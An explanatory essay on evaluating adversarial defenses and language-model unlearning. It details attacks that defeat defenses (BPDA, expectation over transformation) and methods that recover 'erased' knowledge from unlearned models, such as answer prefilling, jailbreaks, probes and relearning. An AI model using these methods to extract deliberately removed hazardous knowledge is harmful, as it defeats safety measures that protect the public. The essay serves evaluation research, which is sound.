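# What Broken Randomized Adversarial Defenses Teach About Evaluating Machine Unlearning

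## What adversarial defenses and unlearning methods claim

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually it is a photograph whose pixels have been changed by amounts too small to notice, so that an image classifier mislabels it. Machine unlearning tries to remove selected data or knowledge from a trained model, for example because a person has asked for private records to be deleted or because the knowledge could help someone do serious harm.

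Researchers judge both defenses against adversarial examples and unlearning methods by whether attacks on them fail. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers found that many defenses had passed this test only because something in their design, often randomness, had disrupted the attacks, and the models were still vulnerable. Some unlearning methods now also rely on random targets, noise or sampling. Whether they repeat the earlier failure depends partly on what their developers claim, and developers use the word "unlearning" for different claims.

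### Attacks as a search

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the model's output for the input x is far from the correct label y. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to raise the same loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates the attack as finding the perturbation δ, within a set S of allowed perturbations, that maximizes L(θ, x + δ, y). For images, S commonly limits the change in each pixel to at most some ε. A typical ε is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps out of 256.

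No one can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so attackers climb towards a solution. Projected gradient descent, the standard method, repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, α sets the step size, and the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point in the allowed set around the original image. The method "descends" on the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. But the search stalls where the gradients don't point in a useful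 direction, and its failure there is not evidence that adversarial examples are absent.

A robustness figure is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and internals, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds an assumption from cryptography that the attacker knows how the defense works, even without access to the weights. A randomized defense's individual random draws may stay secret, as long as the attacker knows their distribution.

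*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is complete, which exploits the defense's details and is limited only by the threat model. Off-the-shelf attacks with default settings are a poor substitute because they were tuned against older defenses.

This effort is necessary because one successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of security, while failed attacks only support it to the extent that they were good attacks. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. In their example, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

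The same asymmetry holds for unlearning, though a successful attack is harder to verify. Anyone can see when a classifier mislabels a slightly altered photograph, but an attacker who gets an "erased" fact out of a language model may have guessed it, or, as Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, the attack may have taught it to the model.

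### Unlearning and its standard of comparison

An unlearning problem starts with a trained model and splits its training data into a forget set, the data to unlearn, and a retain set, the rest. The result is judged against a retrained model, which is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

Early work tried to match that model exactly. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces this work to schemes such as SISA, which splits the training data into shards so that a deletion request requires retraining only on the affected shards. This is rarely practical for large language models because retraining costs too much and outside auditors cannot access the proprietary training data, as *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points out. Developers mostly adjust the finished model instead. The simplest such method, gradient ascent, changes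 the weights to raise the loss on forget-set text, much as an attacker changes an image's pixels to raise the loss on that image.

Three benchmarks supply most of the test material. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 authors invented by a language model, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of those fictional authors. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores unlearned models on six criteria, from verbatim copying to the ability to handle repeated deletion requests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The same paper introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which pushes a model's internal representation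 of forget-set text toward a fixed random vector.

### Three claims about one invented author

The TOFU benchmark includes a fictitious author, Carmen Montenegro, who writes mainly historical fiction. A model can have learned this only from the benchmark's own data. Suppose a developer puts her in the forget set, runs an unlearning method and announces that the model has forgotten her. This could mean that nobody can tell the model from a retrained one (the statistical claim), that its weights no longer contain the fact (the informational claim), or that no permitted attacker can extract the fact (the behavioral claim).

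To refute the statistical claim, a critic must measure a difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one. Maini and colleagues do this with a "truth ratio". For each question, they divide the average probability the model gives to several false answers, such as that Montenegro writes romance, by the probability it gives to a reworded true answer, with both adjusted for length. They compute this ratio for every forget-set question on both models, then compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions rather than just averages. A small p-value indicates that the models differ. When there were two authors to forget, all four methods they tried had p-values below the customary threshold of 0.05, even though the test has little power to find a difference with only forty questions.

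An unlearned model can also differ from a retrained one by making the forgotten answer too unlikely. A model never trained on text about Montenegro would still give historical fiction an ordinary probability, because it is a common genre, so an unlearned model that gives it almost none stands out. Lee and colleagues call this over-unlearning. They measure it with a membership inference attack, which uses the loss on a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. Abnormally high loss can reveal membership as surely as low loss does, so they compare the attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on the retrained one. Most of the eight methods suppressed copying and factual recall to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage by this measure.

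The statistical claim may be unattainable for common methods. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a small average squared distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set. The paper considers two models that saw the same data in a different order and then undergo identical gradient ascent on the forget set. For linear regression with more parameters than data, it proves that the gap between these two models' predictions eventually grows exponentially with the number of steps. Once the gap is wide enough, at most one of them can be close to the retrained model. The same divergence appeared in language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, where the loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% with the order of training. The result covers methods that use only forget-set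 gradients, but many practical methods also use the retain set.

The informational claim is about what the model's hidden representations contain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats the sensitive answer as a random variable and defines the information that remains as the mutual information between the answer and those representations. The paper derives separate bounds for the output and the hidden states. The information in the output can shrink to very little if the decoder, the part that turns internal states into words, becomes insensitive to the answer, while the information in the hidden states depends on the rest of the network. So a model could stop naming Montenegro's genre while its hidden states still carry that information.

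To refute the claim, a critic would have to read the genre off the model's internals or restore the model's use of it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests restoration in image classifiers across twelve unlearning methods. It restores internal features tied to a forgotten class and counts the method as suppression if the later layers start predicting the class again. This test needs a further condition, because a hard enough push on the right features could make a network name almost anything. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) requires a recovered detector to separate inputs that contain the feature from inputs that do not, so a larger output alone is not enough. By this standard, a probe that answers "historical fiction" for every author has not recovered Montenegro's genre. It has to give her that genre and the other forgotten authors theirs, and do so better than the same probe on a retrained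 model.

Eliciting the erased information by any method the threat model permits refutes the behavioral claim. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) gives an example with another TOFU author, whose full name is the erased fact. When given the question and the opening words of the answer, up to the name, the model produced the correct name at a high rate. The leakage score was 0.9, well above the score for the question alone. Standard unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence pattern and left the name in place. A full name is also better evidence than a genre, because hardly anyone could guess it. Whether the result refutes a particular developer's claim depends on access, because only some services let users write the start of the model's answer.

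A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. A model that refuses every question about Montenegro, under every permitted attack, meets the behavioral claim but fails the statistical one, since a retrained model would at least guess. With real people, a model can meet the statistical claim and fail the behavioral one, because a retrained model may still answer correctly from another page in the retain set. A black-box attacker's failure also doesn't show whether the informational claim holds. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly ranks unlearning in levels, from behavioral suppression, which holds against black-box attackers under standard conditions, through weakened representations to true removal.

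Developers do not always separate behavioral claims from informational ones. Li and colleagues write that "even if they are jailbroken, unlearned models lack" the hazardous knowledge a malicious user would need (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals). This behavioral claim rests on an informational one. As support, they report that linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states) and adversarial attacks failed to recover the knowledge, but a better attack can overturn this kind of evidence.

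### Three senses of "obfuscation"

The word "obfuscation" adds to the confusion because writers use it for three unrelated things. In work on adversarial examples, it refers to a kind of gradient masking, which means that a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though successful attacks exist. Athalye and colleagues call the gradients obfuscated when the masking results from a defense's design, which they found in seven of the nine defenses they examined. The defect in this case is in the measurement, because the attack fails even though the model is as vulnerable as before.

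In discussions of unlearning, obfuscation often means concealment, where knowledge is still present in the weights but harder to elicit. Concealment implies nothing about the model's gradients. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about Montenegro may conceal her genre and still have gradients that an attacker can easily use to recover it.

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) uses "obfuscation" in yet another sense, to mean blurring a true answer with false alternatives. The paper represents a model's knowledge as a graph whose links are facts, such as the "born in" link from the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach to Rantzau. Unlearning should leave the model as uncertain about the birthplace as if it had trained without that fact, with uncertainty measured as the entropy of its answers. Obfuscation adds links to wrong places. This moves probability onto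 a few distractors, so the entropy stays too low, and a question that rules out the distractors may bring back the true answer.

Their main test case was WHP+, which trains a model on passages about other people with the target's name substituted for theirs. They applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, for five pairs of real people. They compared it with their own method, DF-MCQ, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options of multiple-choice questions about the target.

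On open-ended questions, both methods seemed to work. Overlap with the correct answer fell from 53.04 to 21.01 with WHP+ and to 10.70 with DF-MCQ. However, the WHP+ model mostly gave wrong answers and refused only 9.23% of the time, while the DF-MCQ model refused 92.72% of the time. The difference between the methods was clearer on five-option questions. The original model chose correctly 74.26% of the time. WHP+ lowered this to 36.73%, still well above the 20% expected by chance, and DF-MCQ lowered it to 18.86%. For one of the five pairs, the WHP+ model did better than the original, with 71.79% against 48.72%.

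The yes/no results are harder to interpret. The WHP+ model answered "yes" to every question about the target, so it scored perfectly when "yes" was correct and zero otherwise. That is a strange side effect of the training, but the model's answers reveal nothing about where Wattenbach was born. The case against WHP+ therefore rests on the multiple-choice result.

The case for DF-MCQ is weaker than its scores suggest, because its training directly rewards flat answers to multiple-choice questions. Such answers are therefore only modest evidence of removal. The model's answers to yes/no questions are more informative. When the experimenters forced an answer, it said "yes" to 77.6% of the true statements and to between 58% and 75% of the false ones, depending on how they constructed the latter. The remaining gap is based on only 23 true statements, and Sun and colleagues attribute it to reasonable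 priors, such as a name that suggests a nationality.

A model that had never been trained on text about Wattenbach would presumably lean toward German-speaking towns for his birthplace. On multiple-choice questions, the DF-MCQ model's entropy was 1.61 for every pair of people, the maximum for five options, and that uniformity might itself reveal the unlearning. Sun and colleagues did not compare the model with a retrained one, so the statistical claim is untested. The informational claim is also untested, because they probed the model only with prompts and did not try fine-tuning or any other attack on the weights. They also concede that they see no clear boundary between obfuscation and unlearning, and argue that with enough false alternatives, the easiest thing for a model to learn would be to drop the true link altogether.

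## Obfuscated gradients in adversarial defenses

Researchers knew before 2018 that training can leave a network with gradients that point the wrong way. That year, Athalye and colleagues found that many new defenses contained a component, such as a rounding step or a random resize, that made the gradients useless regardless of what the network had learned. The developers often hadn't intended this.

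### How a gradient becomes useless

Software computes gradients by backpropagation. It runs the input forward through the model to get the loss, then works backwards through the same steps, multiplying their derivatives together, so one bad derivative can spoil the whole gradient.

Shattered gradients are gradients that don't exist or are incorrect, either because some step has no usable derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. This makes the whole gradient zero, so projected gradient descent (PGD) never leaves its starting point. Adversarial examples still exist, because a slightly larger change can alter a pixel's rounded value. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same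 effect in heavily quantized networks, which store their numbers at low precision. Attackers avoid the problem by building the attack on a full-precision copy of the network.

Numerical instability can produce zero gradients even in models with no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary classifiers trained on voting data. These classifiers often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1. The paper traces the zero gradients to the limits of floating-point numbers and overcomes the problem with a modified loss. This is gradient masking but not obfuscation, because the models were not designed to resist attack.

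A shattered gradient can also look usable. One of the 2018 papers proposed to detect adversarial examples by their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a score based on the distances from an input to its nearest neighbors. The score has a derivative, but it assumes that the nearest neighbors stay the same, and moving the input changes them. The detector's developers tried to evade it with these gradients but failed.

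Stochastic gradients come from test-time randomness in the network or in a transformation of the input. The gradient for one random draw can be a poor guide to the next draw, so an attacker who uses a single draw per step misjudges the true direction. Attackers can correct for this by averaging gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Vanishing or exploding gradients usually come from defenses that run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation treats this loop as one extremely deep network. If each of 200 steps halves the derivative, the product is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. If each step doubles it, the product overflows. In both cases the attacker gets no usable direction for changing the input, although the classifier at the end of the loop may be as fragile as it was without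 the defense.

### Approximating the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues get around shattered gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the unmodified model on the forward pass, then replaces the step that shatters the gradients with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

The simplest case is a preprocessor g that returns something close to its input, as rounding and noise removal do. Let f be the rest of the model, including the loss. Since g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1, the derivative of the function that changes nothing:

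$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

In words, the attacker rounds the image, computes the gradient of the classifier at the rounded image, and applies it to the unrounded one.

A defense that rounds brightness to the nearest tenth changes a pixel of 0.53 to 0.5 before the classifier receives it. If the loss rises by 2 for each unit of brightness the classifier receives, ordinary backpropagation multiplies 2 by the rounding step's derivative of 0, and the attack stops. BPDA replaces that 0 with 1, and the resulting gradient of 2 indicates that brightening the pixel should raise the loss. A first step of 0.015 brings the pixel to 0.545, which still rounds to 0.5, so the loss doesn't change. A second step brings it to 0.560, which rounds to 0.6, and the loss rises by 0.2. The total change of 0.030 is within the usual limit of 0.031.

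A pixel that starts at 0.50 cannot reach the boundary at 0.55 within this limit, so moving it has no effect after rounding. But if brightness values are spread evenly, about 31% of pixels are close enough to the boundary above them to cross it, and each of those jumps by 0.1. The rounded image therefore shifts by 0.031 per pixel on average, as much as the attacker could have achieved without the rounding. This is why the approximation works over a whole image even though it is wrong for nearly every pixel.

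The general form of BPDA replaces any layer that lacks a useful derivative with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Thermometer encoding, another of the 2018 defenses, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the abrupt switches between zero and one with gradual ramps. The forward pass has to stay exact, because when they used the approximation there too, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and failed against PixelDefend, a defense that cleans images with a generative model. Because its gradients are approximate, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

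BPDA can also fail, which makes a defense look stronger than it is. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, studied defenses that add noise to an image and then remove it in many small steps, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too. Backpropagating through all those steps can take too much memory to be practical, so most developers had treated BPDA as the strongest available white-box attack. Lee and Kim backpropagated through the whole process where they could, and through a version with fewer steps where they could not. A defense called GDMP kept 75.59% accuracy under BPDA but only 24.06% under their attack. DISCO, which cleans images by a different technique, fell from 47.18% to zero. More recently, *DiffBreak* attributes the apparent robustness of diffusion-based cleaning to inaccurate gradients and to tests that tried only one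 random cleaning of each image.

### Searching only where the defense does nothing

Some defenses replace the input with the nearest "natural" image before classifying it. Defense-GAN does this with a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. Given an image x, the defense searches for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z). The search takes many steps of gradient descent, so a gradient computed through it tends to vanish or explode.

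Reparameterization avoids differentiating through the defense's search. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), choosing a differentiable h whose outputs the defense leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The defended model f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), which doesn't involve the search. For instance, if a defense moved every point in a plane to the nearest point on a circle, the attacker would consider only points already on the circle and optimize over their angle.

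Against Defense-GAN the natural choice for h is the generator itself. Athalye and colleagues minimized

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell\big(G(z)\big)$$

where the first term keeps the picture close to the original, ℓ is low when the classifier gets it wrong, and c sets the balance between them. This always worked. The average distortion was 0.0027, against 0.0019 for a classifier with no defense, so the generator's own range contains adversarial examples almost as close to the original images as any others.

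These examples would defeat a defense that always found the nearest generated picture. The real Defense-GAN searches imperfectly and tends to shift the examples to slightly different pictures, which often undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA instead, which succeeded only 45% of the time. They had still refuted the principle behind the defense. Its remaining 55% accuracy seems to come from the imprecise search, which is a poor reason to claim that the defense is secure.

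### Nine defenses from one conference

To see how common obfuscated gradients were, Athalye and colleagues turned to ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. By their count, thirteen of its papers were about defenses, and nine of those claimed robustness against white-box attackers without offering a mathematical proof. (The developers of the LID detector said they had not intended it as a defense, but the study included it.)

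The attackers kept to the threat model in each paper and ran between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent, as needed. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), they attacked every test image and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, they attacked 1,000 random images and tried to force a particular wrong label, because many classes are so similar that mistaking one for another, such as two breeds of dog, would prove little. To check that low scores didn't come from rebuilding a defense badly, they also reproduced the developers' original results with the original, weaker attacks. They showed the developers what they had found.

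| Defense | Obfuscation | Images | Limit on change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet | 0.005 on average | 0% |
| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
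| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 on average | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per pixel | 15% |

(The average is a root mean square over all pixels.) Athalye and colleagues count six of the seven defenses with obfuscated gradients as completely broken, including the two that kept 5% and 9% accuracy, and Defense-GAN as partially broken. The defenses' developers had reported much higher accuracy, such as 46% for PixelDefend and more than 60% for the strongest input transformations.

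Three of the teams had also proposed combining their defense with adversarial training, and the table gives results for the defense alone. For thermometer encoding, the reported accuracy of the combined version was 80%, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below adversarial training without the encoding. By obfuscating gradients, the encoding had weakened the attacks used in both training and testing, so the model never learned to withstand a strong attack and its reported accuracy was too high.

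Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) found a flaw in the 2018 re-implementation that had artificially weakened this defense. The original attack does not work on the correct version. However, adversarial examples made on another model worked better than the white-box attack, which suggested that the gradients were still misleading, and a new use of BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.1%. The 2018 conclusion that the defense could be broken was therefore right, although the published evidence for it was wrong. Evaluators can wrongly reject a defense if they re-implement it incorrectly, just as they can wrongly accept one if their attack is too weak.

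### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, adds no component that interferes with gradients. At each training step, PGD looks for the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the network then learns to classify the changed images correctly:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

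The attacker solves the inner maximization and the developer solves the outer minimization. This training succeeds only if the attack works well, so it depends on useful gradients.

The gradients stay useful. Under Athalye and colleagues' attacks, the network still classified 47% of test images correctly, close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported. This is modest robustness, since the network classifies 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but no one had claimed more. The reported result for cascade adversarial training also held up, at only 15%, because its developers had already run a strong attack and reported a low number.

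Years of better attacks have barely lowered the Mądry model's estimated robustness, while most of the other 2018 figures fell to almost nothing at once. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defenses with a standard suite of four attacks called AutoAttack, lists the model's accuracy under attack as 44.04%. The leaderboard's best model scores 73.71% and, like most of the leading entries, uses adversarial training. These figures do not prove that the models are robust.

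However, adversarial training does not rule out gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studied a popular variant of the method and trained each configuration ten times with different random seeds. Among networks trained with identical settings, some looked far more robust under a ten-step white-box attack than under stronger tests. An evaluator therefore has to check each trained model for masking, even when the training method is sound.

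### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of result that suggest an attack failed for reasons unrelated to robustness. Each relies on a comparison whose outcome should be known in advance, so an evaluator can look for them without understanding how the defense works.

One sign of obfuscated gradients is that a one-step attack does better than an iterative one. The one-step attack, known as FGSM, changes every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction of the initial gradient. An iterative attack searches the same set of images but can recompute the gradient at each step, so it should do better. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck. The Mądry network's accuracy falls as expected, from 56.1% after one step to 50.0% after seven and 45.8% after twenty. The developers of stochastic activation pruning had tried only one-step attacks, so they could not have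 noticed this sign.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is equally suspicious. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them, so having them cannot be a disadvantage. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding showed this warning sign. Accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model. The Mądry network showed the expected pattern, with 64.2% accuracy on transferred examples and 50.0% under the equivalent white-box attack. The same reasoning applies to unlearning, where access to a model's weights should never make an erased fact harder to extract.

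An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. As Mądry and colleagues note, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the brightness scale can turn any image into the same uniform gray, which no classifier can label correctly. Yet when Defense-GAN's developers ran an attack without a limit, it fooled their most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%. Such low rates show only that the attack did not work, so they can't be used to judge the defense.

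Random guessing should not succeed where a gradient-based search has failed. If an evaluator tries 100,000 or more random changes within the limit and one of them fools the model, the search missed an adversarial example.

The last sign is a success rate that fails to rise as the limit grows. A larger limit permits every change that a smaller one does, so success should never fall, and a much larger limit should make the attack much more successful. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found that the success of a standard attack on one of its voting models went up and down as the limit increased.

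### A defense that passes all five tests

The five signs can show that an attack is faulty, but an attack with none of them may still be faulty. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case of masking. Many researchers used it as a pass-or-fail test anyway. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and uses a defense from one of them as a counterexample.

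*Parametric Noise Injection*, by Rakin, He and Fan (2018), is a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals during both training and use. Each value v becomes v + αη, where η is freshly drawn Gaussian noise and α is a noise strength that the network learns through adversarial training. In their tests on CIFAR-10, iterative attacks beat one-step attacks, white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and larger perturbation limits raised the attacks' success rate, up to 100%. They skipped the random-sampling test, reasoning that it matters only if gradient-based attacks find no adversarial examples, and theirs did find some. They marked all five items on the checklist for obfuscated gradients as passed and concluded that stochastic gradients were not the main source of the improvement.

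Popovic and colleagues retrained the defense on ImageNet and attacked it with gradients averaged over many draws of the noise. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, a ten-step attack left an ordinary adversarially trained network with 50.94% accuracy. Adding noise to the weights seemed to raise this to 60.60%, but when the attack averaged 25 draws at each step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. The same reversal occurred in all sixteen configurations they tried, across two architectures and two limits. With an averaged one-step attack, seven of the sixteen still appeared better than the network without noise, so averaging alone did not always expose the problem.

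The counterexample is incomplete because Popovic and colleagues did not repeat the five tests on their own networks. They relied on Rakin and colleagues' results, which came from smaller networks and a different dataset. Their figures show that the iterative attack also beat the one-step attack on the new networks, but the other four signs remain unchecked there.

When Rakin and colleagues trained a network with noise on the weights and then switched the noise off for testing, accuracy under PGD dropped from 45.94% to 31.45%, while a network trained without noise kept 39.14%. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Training with noise had therefore left the underlying network more vulnerable than ordinary adversarial training would have, and the noise had hidden this from the attack. They noticed the drop and raised the possibility of obfuscation, but dismissed it, partly because accuracy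 stopped falling after about 40 attack steps. However, more steps are a poor substitute for averaging gradients over many draws of the noise if each step follows the gradient for a single draw.

The signs probably did not appear because the noise only weakened the attack. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, so more steps and larger perturbation limits help, and an attack with no limit eventually succeeds. The five signs are good at detecting a search that has failed, as it had for Defense-GAN. They are much less sensitive to an attack that works but overstates accuracy by ten or fifteen points, which is the usual gain when a developer adds a new component to a network that is already somewhat robust.

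Even smaller evaluation errors can change which defense seems best. Adding the MeanSparse component to the top model on RobustBench appeared to raise its accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack using BPDA reduced the modified model's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without the component.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack that averages gradients to the list, and concede that even this may miss some cases. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects that most of the tests give only a yes-or-no answer, and proposes measures of how badly a network's gradients are masked. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) instead define six automatic indicators that the attack's optimization has gone wrong, each with a fix, and test them on more than fifteen models.

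## Randomized defenses and expectation over transformation

The standard attack on randomized models now averages gradients over many random draws, the same correction that exposed the weakness of parametric noise injection. Researchers still disagree about how many draws the attack needs and what should count as a success.

### Why one draw misleads

Write r for everything a defense decides at random during one run, such as the noise it adds to an image or the neurons it switches off. Once r is fixed, the defended model is an ordinary network, and backpropagation gives its exact gradient. But the model will draw a new r when it classifies the finished adversarial example, and a change that raises the loss under one draw may lower it under the next. An attacker who doesn't know the next draw can only aim at the average, so expectation over transformation (EOT) maximizes the expected loss.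 Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[L(x,r)\right]=\mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x L(x,r)\right]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(x,r_i)$$

The first step holds because an expectation is a weighted sum, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. The second step replaces the expectation with an average over k random draws. Each draw's gradient is correct on average, and averaging k independent draws divides the random error by √k.

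Suppose that the true gradient for some pixel is 1, and that a single draw adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. PGD uses only the gradient's sign to choose which way to move the pixel, and one draw gets the sign right about 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws, a common number in published evaluations, raises this to about 67%. Averaging 400 draws reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.5 and gets the sign right about 98% of the time, but requires 400 passes through the model for every step. Momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, spreads some of the averaging over successive steps.

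Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) originally devised EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* because adversarial images tended to stop working when the angle or lighting changed. They optimized for the average result over random viewpoints, lighting and camera noise. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times. The classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognized a turtle in 2. They had to guess how physical conditions would vary. A defense's randomness is easier to handle because an attacker who knows how the defense works can sample from its exact distribution.

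EOT does not repair gradients that are useless for reasons other than randomness. If a defense adds noise to a pixel and then rounds it, the gradient is zero for almost every draw, so averaging over draws also gives zero, even though the expected loss does change with the pixel. Attackers then need to combine EOT with a gradient approximation such as BPDA.

### Random resizing and activation pruning

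Two of the defenses from ICLR 2018 relied on randomness alone. One of them, random resizing and padding, rescales a 299×299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels square, then places it at a random position in a 331×331 frame of zeros. This allows 12,528 arrangements. Its developers attacked it by optimizing over a small fixed set of arrangements, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible".

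Athalye and colleagues (2018) found that this attack had overfitted to its fixed set of arrangements. They instead drew new arrangements at every step, without needing to go through all of them. The model's accuracy fell to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

Stochastic activation pruning is a less straightforward case. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten draws at each step, which reduced accuracy to just under 10% when an attack counted as successful only if all ten answers were wrong. However, that result was for their flawed re-implementation of the defense, and it was the later attack with BPDA that broke the correct version. Pruning also violates EOT's assumption that the distribution of r does not depend on the input. The defense selects which neurons to switch off according to their activations, which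 depend on the image. Averaging gradients leaves out that effect.

### What counts as a successful attack

A randomized model may label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose it is right on 70% of runs. If the attacker needs only one wrong label in ten runs, the attack succeeds about 97% of the time, but if all ten must be wrong, it almost never succeeds. The model's average accuracy on this image is 0.7, yet a majority vote over many runs will nearly always be right. An evaluation is therefore hard to interpret unless it states how it combines results across runs.

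Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, argue for judging a randomized defense by its averaged prediction. Their defense cleans images by random sampling, and they found many images whose predicted label varied when the model averaged about 10 runs but was consistently correct with about 150. An evaluator who averaged only 10 runs could mistake a chance misclassification for an adversarial example.

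The case for the stricter rule rests on how people use these systems. *DiffBreak* points out that a login system may block someone after ten attempts, but a spammer can resend the same message indefinitely. Either attacker needs the system to miss only once. Whichever rule evaluators choose, they should also apply it to unaltered images, since some of those will fail by chance too.

The choice also changes which attack is best. EOT optimizes an image to be misclassified on average over the random draws, while an attacker who needs only one misclassification might do better with an image that is badly misclassified on a few draws.

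### Random image transformations

The random resizing defense used one kind of transformation. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which randomly selects transformations from a large pool, including blurring, cropping, color changes and compression, and applies them in random order. They reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defenses.

*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) traced much of that figure to poor gradients. BaRT's developers had used a version of BPDA in which small neural networks imitate the transformations. Each output pixel in those networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so the networks could not imitate a crop that moves pixels much farther across a 224-pixel image. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet,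 this attack left a rebuilt BaRT with 52.32% accuracy. Treating every transformation as if it did nothing gave a better approximation and lowered accuracy to 36.49%. Using exact gradients wherever they existed lowered it to 25.24%.

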